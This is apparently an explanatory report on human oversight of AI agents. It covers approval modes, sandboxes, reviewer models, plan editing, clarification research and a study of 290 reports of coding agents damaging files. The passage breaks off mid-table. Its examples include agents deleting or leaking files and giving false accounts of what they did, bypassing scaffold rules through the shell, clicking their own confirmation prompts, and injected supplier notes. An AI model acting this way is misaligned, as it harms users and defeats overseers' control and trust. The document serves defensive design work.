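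The task agent first attempts practice tasks, 30 for OSWorld 2.0 and 48 for ScienceBoard, a benchmark of work in scientific programs. Other models wrote these tasks, and the attempts are not scored. The meta-agent reads the traces of these attempts, looks for repeated work and missing operations, and either edits one library or combines two. The task agent then tries the new library on the practice tasks and on 15 scored tasks from the real benchmark. The meta-agent never sees the scored tasks or their scores, but the system uses the scores to choose which libraries to develop further. After 30 new libraries, the system keeps the one that scored highest on those 15 tasks.

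| Interface for Qwen3.8-27B | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 5.6% (6 of 108) | 41.4% (70 of 169) |
| Code, no library | 15.7% (17) | – |
| Code and starting library | 19.4% (21) | 55.0% (93) |
| Code and evolved library | 21.3% (23) | 58.6% (99) |

Agashe and colleagues emphasise that 21.3% is 3.8 times the score of the same model with a fixed interface. That compares the top and bottom rows, which also differ in scaffold. Of the 17 additional tasks solved, 11 came with the switch to code, four with the starting library and only two with evolution. The agent solved the same 11 tasks with the starting and evolved libraries, and another 22 with only one of the two. The standard error of the difference is therefore √22, or nearly five tasks, and a gain of two could easily be chance. On ScienceBoard, evolution added six tasks, which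 is also less than one standard error if the samples are treated as independent.

With the evolved library, the small model also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0. The small model cost $1.10 per attempt, compared with $72.40 for Claude. However, Claude worked through the screen, so this result is better evidence for giving a cheap model direct access to code than for evolving its tools. The $1.10 excludes the cost of building the library. Testing 31 libraries on 45 tasks each takes 1,395 attempts, or about $1,500 at the same price.

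Choosing the best library by its results on 15 tasks is unreliable. One early ScienceBoard library solved 11 of them on its first test and 7 on its second. Agashe and colleagues therefore retested the leading libraries every five steps on ScienceBoard, but found this too slow and expensive on OSWorld 2.0. The final scores on both benchmarks also include the 15 tasks used for selection, which may slightly inflate the evolved libraries' results.

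Individual traces do show useful inventions. In a task about delivering photos to clients, the agent with the starting library had to write its own connection to the browser and took 37 calls to reach a message with instructions. With an evolved library that already had functions for reading web pages, the agent reached the message in 11 calls, finished the task in 167 calls instead of 299, and scored full marks instead of half. But this was a chosen example, and across all 108 tasks the average number of calls fell only from 163 to 162.

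### What the automated loop leaves out

Agent S4 selects libraries by their scores on graded tasks. A library that led the agent to break a restriction would lose points only if a checker tested for the breach. The meta-agent's instructions call for functions that work across many tasks and have documentation that agents can find and read. The instructions don't require that a person be able to follow what the functions do, and the selection process doesn't measure this.

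Some evolved functions happen to be easy to follow. One accepts or rejects listed changes in a Word document and returns the count, which is far clearer than a series of edits to the file's underlying code. With others, the person in charge sees less of what the agent does. An evolved browser function sends requests from inside a tab where the user is already logged in and returns a whole mailbox as data, so the accountant would see no messages opening on her screen. If the mail service accepted it, a similar request could also send raw invoice rows in her name without using the restricted tool.

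In Agent S4, the scaffold's permissions don't evolve, so a firm can use them to block such requests. Somebody still has to review the new functions, and the selected ScienceBoard library had grown from 15 functions to 64. To select for readability, the firm could show the accountant sample traces from each leading library, ask her what the agent changed and sent, and reject any library whose traces she can't interpret correctly.

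## Making actions that people can read and undo

Whether the accountant can interpret a trace depends largely on which actions the agent had available. Suppose the agent has reconciled September and now has to email the auditor. It could use either of these actions:

```
send_totals_to_auditor   month: 2026-09

python3 close_month.py --period 2026-09
```

The accountant can see from the tool call what it will do, but would have to read the script that the Python command runs to find out whether it emails the totals, emails the raw rows or deletes the invoices.

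A tool's clear name is reliable only if its code can't do anything other than what the name says. The tool send_totals_to_auditor calculates the totals itself, so its name describes every call correctly. The name send_file_to_auditor is also clear, but a request to use that tool on report.csv doesn't reveal that the file contains raw rows.

Even a small edit can be hard to recognise in a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission for a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking for permission to run `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file. Short commands can hide even more. `cargo build` normally just compiles a program, but if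 the program depends on malicious code, the command can read the user's private keys.

### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any harm. They classified 100 reports by hand, had an agent classify all 290, and reviewed its labels.

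Of the reports of harm and attacks, 44% involved overwritten files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. Where the reports show whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

Most reports had several causes. The model contributed to 168, for example by deleting files it was supposed to rename, and weaknesses in the scaffold contributed to 218. In 77 reports, agents could use the shell to bypass rules that covered only the scaffold's built-in tools. An agent that couldn't open a file with the reading tool could still print it with `cat`. In 52, a filter checked the text of commands but not their effect. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm`, for instance, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file.

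The user's review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched approval off, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to approval fatigue. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. At least six reports had both problems.

These figures can't show how often agents damage files, since people rarely post about sessions that went well. They also don't show that asking for approval would have prevented the 80 cases, because the users might have seen only uninformative commands and allowed them.

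### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues propose applying controls to files instead of to the text of commands. They built YoloFS, named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run everything without approval. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem. When the agent edits an existing file, YoloFS applies the edit to a copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent. The agent sees the changes, but the original files stay as they were.

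At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If a command meant to format documents deletes two of them, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the agent can't hide a mistake from the user by undoing it.

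Undo can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS controls access in advance. If the agent tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file's path and whether the program is trying to read or write it. The user can answer once or set a *standing rule*, a permission that applies to later actions of the same kind. The rule covers a file or folder, so it applies to `cat`, a Python script or any other program. The agent can't change the rules. YoloFS's reading and writing speeds stayed within 2% of the ordinary filesystem's.

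### What the tests showed

The researchers gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose code the agent couldn't see. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex first tried each command in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. It then asked to run the command outside the sandbox, without saying what the command would do to the files.

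With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three, it judged the changes normal. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion to be part of the process. YoloFS still held the changes in these three tasks for the user to reject.

The researchers also ran 112 simple file tasks to count how often each system interrupted the user:

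| System | Tasks completed | Approval requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

The count excludes the final review. If the user reviewed the changes after every task, they would have to respond up to 1.4 times per task with YoloFS, more than with Claude Code alone. In a long session, one review could cover many commands, but the list of changes would also be longer.

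No people took part in these tests. A program answered the approval requests, and nobody checked whether a user would notice a deleted folder in the final list. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. The results are good evidence that showing an agent the effects of its commands helps it correct itself, but they don't show how well people would review those effects.

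### Previews, drafts and undo in other software

YoloFS covers only files, so if a script sends an email or changes a record in an online accounting system, the effect is immediate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other software could also show effects, reverse changes and block access, but its developers would have to build these features.

A *preview* shows an action's effect before it happens. The software should work out the effect from the action itself, since the agent's description may be wrong. The preview has to match what happens later. Suppose the accountant approves September's totals, and another invoice arrives before the email goes out. If the tool recalculates the totals before sending the email, the auditor will receive figures the accountant never saw.

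A *draft* avoids this problem. The tool saves the exact message, and the accountant sends or deletes it. Some email programs instead send a message after a short delay, but this protects her only if she is watching. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a tool can now respond to a call with a request for more information, then finish when the scaffold repeats the call with the answer. send_totals_to_auditor could use this to show the accountant the draft and pause for her decision, provided the scaffold puts the question to her and not to the model.

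*Undo* requires the software to save the old value before changing it. A tool that moves a payment from one supplier to another, for example, should record the original supplier and reverse only that change, because restoring a snapshot of the whole ledger would erase anything a colleague had entered since. Programmers often rely on Git, which stores earlier versions of files, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it doesn't track files outside the project or files it has been set to ignore, which often include sensitive ones. They also note that an agent can delete the stored history.

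Previews and undo commands are easier to build for narrow operations. The developer of a tool that moves one payment knows exactly what it changes, so she can write a preview and an undo command for it. She can't do that for every possible shell script, or for every call that a generic tool could make to the accounting system's API.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Some actions in the accountant's job have effects that no undo command can fully reverse:

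| Action | What can be reversed | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a file | Everything, if a copy exists and nobody has used the changed version | Held-back changes and snapshots |
| Move a payment to another supplier | The record, but not decisions people made while it was wrong | Preview and a saved old value |
| Read a password or a private invoice | Nothing, though the firm can replace the password | Blocking access in advance |
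| Email the auditor | Nothing once he has received it; a correction leaves him with both messages | A draft that waits for approval |
| Pay a supplier | The money, if the supplier or bank returns it | A draft payment and a limit on the amount |

An action can also be easy to undo in one system and permanent in another. If the agent copies raw rows into report.csv, the accountant can delete the file, but the auditor may already have a copy if the folder automatically shares its contents with him. A developer therefore has to check where the data goes next before treating an action as reversible.

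### MCP's labels for tools

A scaffold can treat risky tools more carefully if it knows which ones they are. MCP provides four optional labels for this purpose, which its maintainers describe on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The last column gives suitable values for the accountant's email tool:

| Label | Meaning if true | If the label is missing | send_totals_to_auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
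| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | false |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | false |
| openWorldHint | It deals with people or systems outside | true | true |

The labels default to the riskiest values, so a tool without them counts as one that may destroy data. The July 2026 revision of MCP lists no changes to the labels.

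The email tool shows a gap in this scheme. Sending an email only adds something, so destructiveHint is false, yet nobody can take the email back. A scaffold that asks for approval only when a tool is destructive would send the email without asking. The independent MCP Blog (2026) describes two possible additions, one for tools whose effects can be undone and one for tools that send data out. An interest group in the Model Context Protocol project is considering six proposals to change the labels.

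Scaffolds also can't rely on a stranger's labels, because a malicious developer can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. MCP therefore requires scaffolds to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation of an official programming library, tells developers never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers. The accountant's firm can use the labels its own developer wrote, but it should set the permissions for a supplier's tools itself.

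The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most scaffolds treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. No scaffold showed the labels in its approval requests. The maintainers recommend using the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, and relying on sandboxes or network controls where a firm needs a guarantee. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the screen design to the developer.

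Labels on single tools also miss risks that come from combining tools. read_invoice looks safe because it changes nothing, but it gives the agent private data and may include a hostile supplier's note. If another tool can send files outside the firm, an attacker has everything needed to steal the data. One remedy the maintainers discuss is for the scaffold, once the agent has read untrusted text, to require approval for any action that could send data out.

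### Screens for people and agents

When an agent works through the screen, the accountant can see the buttons and forms it uses. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to design such screens for both users, starting from Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a standard set of design principles for human users. Several suit agents as they are, including consistency and error prevention. Others need adapting because an agent sees separate screenshots and may miss a message that appears for two seconds. It also may not know what an unlabelled icon does.

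They proposed four additions:

- Keep important information visible, with text labels that don't depend on hovering over a button.
- Keep layouts and controls in consistent places.
- Provide explicit controls for going forward, going back and recovering at each step.
- Provide simple documentation and list common procedures as skills the agent can carry out.

To test these, they built versions of a word processor with the same 63 functions but different screens. The baseline followed Nielsen's heuristics without the additions. In one comparison, the baseline required the user to drag an image to rotate it, while the revised version had buttons for rotating and moving it. Three agents attempted the same tasks on both versions, with at most 30 steps per task. These are the results with all four additions:

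| Agent | Success, baseline | Success, revised | Average time, baseline | Average time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 59% | 129 s | 62 s |
| OpenCUA-7B | 12% | 54% | 224 s | 149 s |
| Agent-S3, with GPT-5.4 mini and UI-TARS-7B | 21% | 61% | 280 s | 140 s |

Each addition also helped on its own, by 10 to 35 percentage points, although the agent was slower in three of the 12 comparisons.

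These gains are probably larger than most designers would see. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had changed, and the agents used small models. The full revision also gave agents shortcuts and written procedures, so not all of the gain comes from a clearer screen. The researchers did not test a large current model, which may already handle unlabelled icons.

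The evidence on human users is much weaker. Four volunteers, all computer science or AI researchers, compared six screenshots of each version and mostly judged the two versions equal in appearance and usability. Because they didn't use either version to do any work, the comparison could reveal an obviously ugly or confusing screen, but not one that slows people down or causes more mistakes.

### Where people's and agents' needs conflict

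People and agents often benefit from the same changes. A button that reads "Send totals to auditor" is clearer to both than a paper-plane icon. A lasting message that the email was sent helps the agent avoid sending it again, and the accountant can still read it when she returns from lunch. Both can also recover from mistakes more easily when every step has a visible way to undo it.

The needs of agents and people conflict when a design has to suit different ways of working. Visible labels help an agent that can't interpret icons, but labels on 63 functions leave less room for the document. Liu and colleagues recommend a single explicit path through a task because alternatives can confuse agents, whereas an experienced accountant may prefer her keyboard shortcuts. She may also find it easier to drag an image because she can see it move. A designer can often keep both controls, for example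 by adding rotation buttons and still letting people drag.

How much work each action should do is harder to decide. If the agent matches 400 invoices in one call, the accountant sees one action instead of 400 she could follow. Making a separate call for each invoice would cost more and produce a trace too long for her to read. Instead, the tool can return only the mismatches to the agent and save a record for the accountant that lists each invoice, its payment and any change.

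A shared screen also lets the agent answer confirmation prompts meant for a person. Software often asks "Are you sure?" before an important action, and the agent can click "Yes" itself. Clear labels make the button easier for it to find. YoloFS avoids this by refusing to let the agent commit changes. The accounting package similarly needs to put the button that releases the auditor's email where the agent can't reach it, such as in an app on the accountant's phone.

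## Agreeing on the task before work starts

The accountant can stop a wrong email when she is asked to confirm it on her phone, but by then the agent has already prepared it. Many such mistakes begin with an ambiguous instruction. Suppose she writes, "Sort out September's supplier invoices and let the auditor have the figures." She might mean only the totals, but the agent could send him every invoice line and still have done what she asked.

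Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied office tasks that agents had failed and found four kinds of missing information: the goal, the constraints, the inputs, and the context, such as which team "the team" means. For the accountant, these gaps leave four things to settle:

| To settle | What her instruction leaves open |
|---|---|
| The goal | Whether "sort out" means correcting the records or listing the differences |
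| The limits | Whether "the figures" are totals or invoice lines |
| The assumptions the agent may make | Whether the totals include value added tax (VAT) |
| What counts as done | Whether the totals can go out while some invoices still don't match |

She can write a fuller instruction, the agent can ask her questions, or it can show her a plan to edit.

### Written instructions

The accountant can write an instruction in a few minutes and reuse it every month. Some products also read a file of standing instructions at the start of each job. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 14 of 21 agent products let users write rules of some kind. They point out that people leave out context they take for granted, which even a perfect model couldn't recover. An instruction can also authorise too much. If the accountant writes "follow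 any notes on the invoices", meaning the payment terms, she also authorises the agent to follow any note an attacker has hidden there. Rules in ordinary language also work only if the model obeys them.

Pu and colleagues measured how much missing details reduce agents' success by removing one or two from the instructions for tasks that agents could already do. On a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with the full instruction, 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. When the agent could ask a simulated user questions, the scores rose to 73.7% and 80.6%, respectively. Gaps in ordinary instructions probably do less harm, because the researchers deliberately made half the test set from tasks that agents had always failed without the missing detail.

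The experiments also included tasks in which a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail. Agents often responded by making a confident wrong assumption, whereas leaving the detail out entirely could prompt them to ask. An instruction to give the auditor "the figures" may therefore be riskier than one that doesn't say what to give.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A question interrupts the accountant and may hold up the work until she replies. Too many questions also make her trust the agent less. A question is worth asking when the expected harm from a wrong guess is greater than the expected harm from asking.

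Pu and colleagues had a model score each detail as criticality × (1 − guessability), with both values set at 0, 0.5 or 1, to choose which details to remove. The same formula can rank possible questions. The scores below are illustrative and are based on the agent having both the firm's ordinary mail tool and the restricted one.

| Possible question | Criticality | Guessability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
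| What may the auditor receive? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| May the totals go out while some invoices don't match? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the totals include VAT? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Which year's September? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| How should the list of mismatches be sorted? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two questions are worth asking. The accountant answers "Summary totals only" and "No, wait for me." For VAT, the agent can check August's email to the auditor and state what it finds as an assumption. The score doesn't account for whether the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats that as a separate condition for a useful question.

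Timing matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. These are the success rates on the tool-use benchmark, again with three attempts per task:

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
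| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These runs took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. An explanation of the goal had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through a run. Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about inputs stay useful until about halfway, but the 36% at that point is barely above the 33% for runs that never received them, and the groups were small.

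Their abstract also claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this for missing constraints. The success rate was 68% when the missing detail was supplied 90% of the way through and 56% when it was never supplied. A late answer can still help if the agent can rework what it has done, but it can't help the accountant once the auditor has the invoice lines.

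### Agents that ask too little or too much

Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each, all with a detail missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late for most questions about the goal. The 52% rate doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 is an "over-clarifier", as the researchers call it, because an agent could do without some of the missing details but not others.

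An agent that doesn't ask may make something up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing tool inputs.

Telling an agent to ask more questions tends to add weaker ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested this on agents that write database queries. When the agent had to ask two questions, most concerned real ambiguities that the researchers had marked in advance. When it had to ask ten, an average of 4.8 concerned those ambiguities, 2.9 concerned details that didn't matter, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

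Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only written guidance either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training a model with two rewards. The first teaches the model when to ask, and depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second teaches it what to ask, and depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer.

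A designer who tests an agent only on vague instructions can't detect needless questions, because an agent that always asks would get a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore also tests on complete instructions. Its trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right choice for 84% of all instructions. Other methods that asked questions at similar rates differed substantially in how often they made the right choice.

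### Plans that the person can edit

An agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed, but a plan can also reveal a wrong assumption that neither it nor the user thought to mention. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system built around such plans. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then lists its steps in ordinary language, and the user can rewrite them, add comments or ask for a new plan. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. The developers considered writing plans as Python programs, which would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

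Even when a request is clear, the user may be able to improve the agent's plan. In one example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one.

To measure the benefit of human help, Mozannar and colleagues tested an agent on 162 research questions, with a language model playing the user. This simulated user had a human-written solution to each question and instructions not to reveal the answer. The success rate rose from 30.3% without the simulated user to 51.9% with it. However, the simulated user could also help during the work, and it gave the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, when the agent had none. The gain is about 35 tasks, and the simulated user answered about 29, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the shared plan contributed.

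Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each. They often edited plans to add personal preferences, and several wanted more questions when a task was vague. Two preferred to get all the questions at once. Three were disappointed when the agent didn't incorporate their changes to the plan. One participant found that the agent had assumed the user lived outside Washington State when it looked up aquarium prices. If the plan had listed that assumption, the participant could have corrected it before the search began.

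### When editing helped and when a wrong plan won trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing in a controlled experiment with 248 people recruited online. Each person supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, three with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions step by step, some could do both and some could do neither. The table compares the two groups that couldn't correct the agent's actions, so the only difference is whether they could edit the plan. The trust column covers the group that couldn't edit.

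| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

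Editing significantly improved the results only for the currency task and significantly worsened them only for the alarm task. The other differences could be due to chance. He et al. also rated the plans and found that editing lowered the average quality of all three correct ones.

People trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' clear, logical structure, which made them look right. The agent sometimes succeeded despite a flawed plan, and still paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time. It failed most clearly on the currency task, where the user wanted two trades. The plan put both in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, but anyone reading the plan would see both trades and could reasonably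 expect both to happen. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan.

A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result. Of 717 runs that started with a top-rated plan, 235 produced a wrong result. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct the agent's actions but not its plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

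The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. The participants also worked on tasks someone else had written, and had no preferences or private knowledge to add. The accountant, by contrast, knows her suppliers and her agreement with the auditor. Her edits are more likely to help when they supply such facts than when they rearrange the agent's steps.

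### Changing the plan during the work

Participants in that experiment couldn't return to the plan once work had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for scientific researchers that lets users revise the plan as work proceeds. The plan sits in the user's own document, and the user can run one step, correct its output, change the later steps and continue. The user can also take over a step, as the accountant might do with the disputed invoices.

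Sixteen researchers each did two tasks from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one in a chat window with the same underlying agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. With Cocoa, the researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and added 12. They spent 34% of the Cocoa session just reading output, compared with 54% of the chat session.

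Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether the results were more accurate. Because the chat version had no editable plan, the study also can't separate the benefit of editing a plan in advance from the benefit of changing it later. Participants' comments suggest that changing the plan later mattered. Several checked a list of papers before letting the agent continue, so that a bad list wouldn't spoil the later steps. Seven participants then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and found it most helpful for reviewing literature and planning projects at an early stage.

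### What a refused plan means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the post doesn't define a rejection or give the number of plans counted.

Users who reject a plan may only want changes. If users eventually accepted every plan, but sent back 64 versions for every 100 they accepted, the rejection rate would be 39% even though nobody had abandoned a task. Plans also give people more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the two rates would differ even if users read both equally carefully. The figures also don't show whether users rejected the right plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people changed many plans that were already correct.

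The contrast suggests that people are willing to intervene at the planning stage. To learn more, a firm could record whether each refusal led to an edit, a new plan or the end of the job. It could also put a known error in some test plans to see who finds it.

### The plan for September

After the accountant's two answers, the agent could show her this plan:

```
Goal: reconcile September 2026's supplier invoices with the payments,
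and email the auditor the month's totals.

Your limit: "Summary totals only."

Assumptions (please correct any that are wrong)
  The totals include VAT, as in August's email to the auditor.
  Invoices paid in cash will appear as unpaid.

Steps
  1. List the mismatches (find_invoice_mismatches). This changes nothing.
  2. Look for the cause of each (read_invoice, search_payments).
     This changes nothing.
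  3. Show you the list, then wait for your decision.
  4. Draft the auditor's email (send_totals_to_auditor).
     The email leaves the firm only when you release it.

Done when: you have decided on every mismatch, and the auditor has
received one email with the totals.
```

The scaffold should copy her restriction word for word. If the agent paraphrased it as "share September's totals with the auditor", the plan would lose the word "only" and no longer rule out sending the invoice lines as well. The scaffold also needs to include the plan in the model's input on every turn, since agents on long jobs tend to lose track of restrictions.

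Before adding a step to the plan later, such as exporting invoice rows to a file, the agent should show her the change and wait for her approval. When she makes a change herself, the agent usually doesn't need to ask her to confirm it, and three of Magentic-UI's twelve testers found such confirmations excessive. But an agent misled by a supplier's note might depart from the plan without proposing a change. None of the four steps needs the firm's ordinary mail tool, so the scaffold can remove the agent's access to it when she accepts the plan.

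## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The accountant has accepted the plan for September, but the agent will still take dozens of actions that she hasn't seen. Her firm has to decide which of them need her approval. Suppose the developer has added a tool for moving payments. The agent finds a payment of 360.00 that a colleague recorded against the wrong supplier and immediately tries to move it. Under the plan, the accountant decides what to do about each mismatch, so this would be *overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

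### Four arrangements for one action

| Arrangement | What happens when the agent tries to move the payment |
|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The scaffold pauses and shows the accountant the call, as it did for every invoice the agent read. She allows or refuses it. |
| Standing rules | The scaffold applies the rule she set earlier for changes to the accounts: allow, ask or never. |
| Sandbox | The agent can move the payment in a copy of the accounts. The scaffold asks her only if the agent tries to reach the live accounts. |
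| Automated reviewer | Another model compares the call with her instructions. It should block the call and return the reason to the agent, which can then ask her. |

Requiring approval for every action takes no preparation and lets the accountant veto any of them, but it also interrupts her constantly. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval requests in 15. They note that one coding task can produce dozens of requests.

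People often create standing rules in the middle of a job. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Wang and colleagues warn that such permissions accumulate because nothing later narrows them.

In a setting that OpenAI calls "on-request", Codex can work freely inside its sandbox and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside it. Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that each new capability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox with wide limits also protects little. Wang and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 because its sandbox let a development task write to production systems.

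An automated reviewer can decide whether to approve an action in the person's place. OpenAI argues that the reviewer should be a separate model because the working agent is optimised to finish the task and may treat a boundary as one more obstacle. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the tools' results, which might contain hostile text. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

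Products combine these arrangements. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex, the reviewer answers requests to cross the sandbox's boundary without changing the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in Claude Code, a "never" rule blocks an action in every mode, and an "ask" rule sends the request to the user even when the reviewer is on. But in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that commercial agents tend to offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control it. However the firm divides the decisions, approving actions one at a time can miss a forbidden result that the agent builds from permitted steps, as Hossain and colleagues warn.

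### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when people face many approval requests. The problem is older than AI agents. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites human-factors research in which many confirmations led people to trust automation too readily and ignore alarms.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. An earlier post gave 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve.

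According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either run it without approval or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which in practice allows nearly anything.

Programmers describe the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. The answers below overlap.

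| Practitioners' account of their own behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Several blamed deadlines. The interviewees were volunteers describing their own behavior, and Salerno and colleagues think they probably undercounted the people who had become less careful.

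They conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. If the accountant hurriedly approves twenty exports, a system that learns from her clicks might allow the twenty-first without asking, even though she never decided that exports were safe.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

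### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how well people catch a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers coded in a project set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

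People reportedly blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
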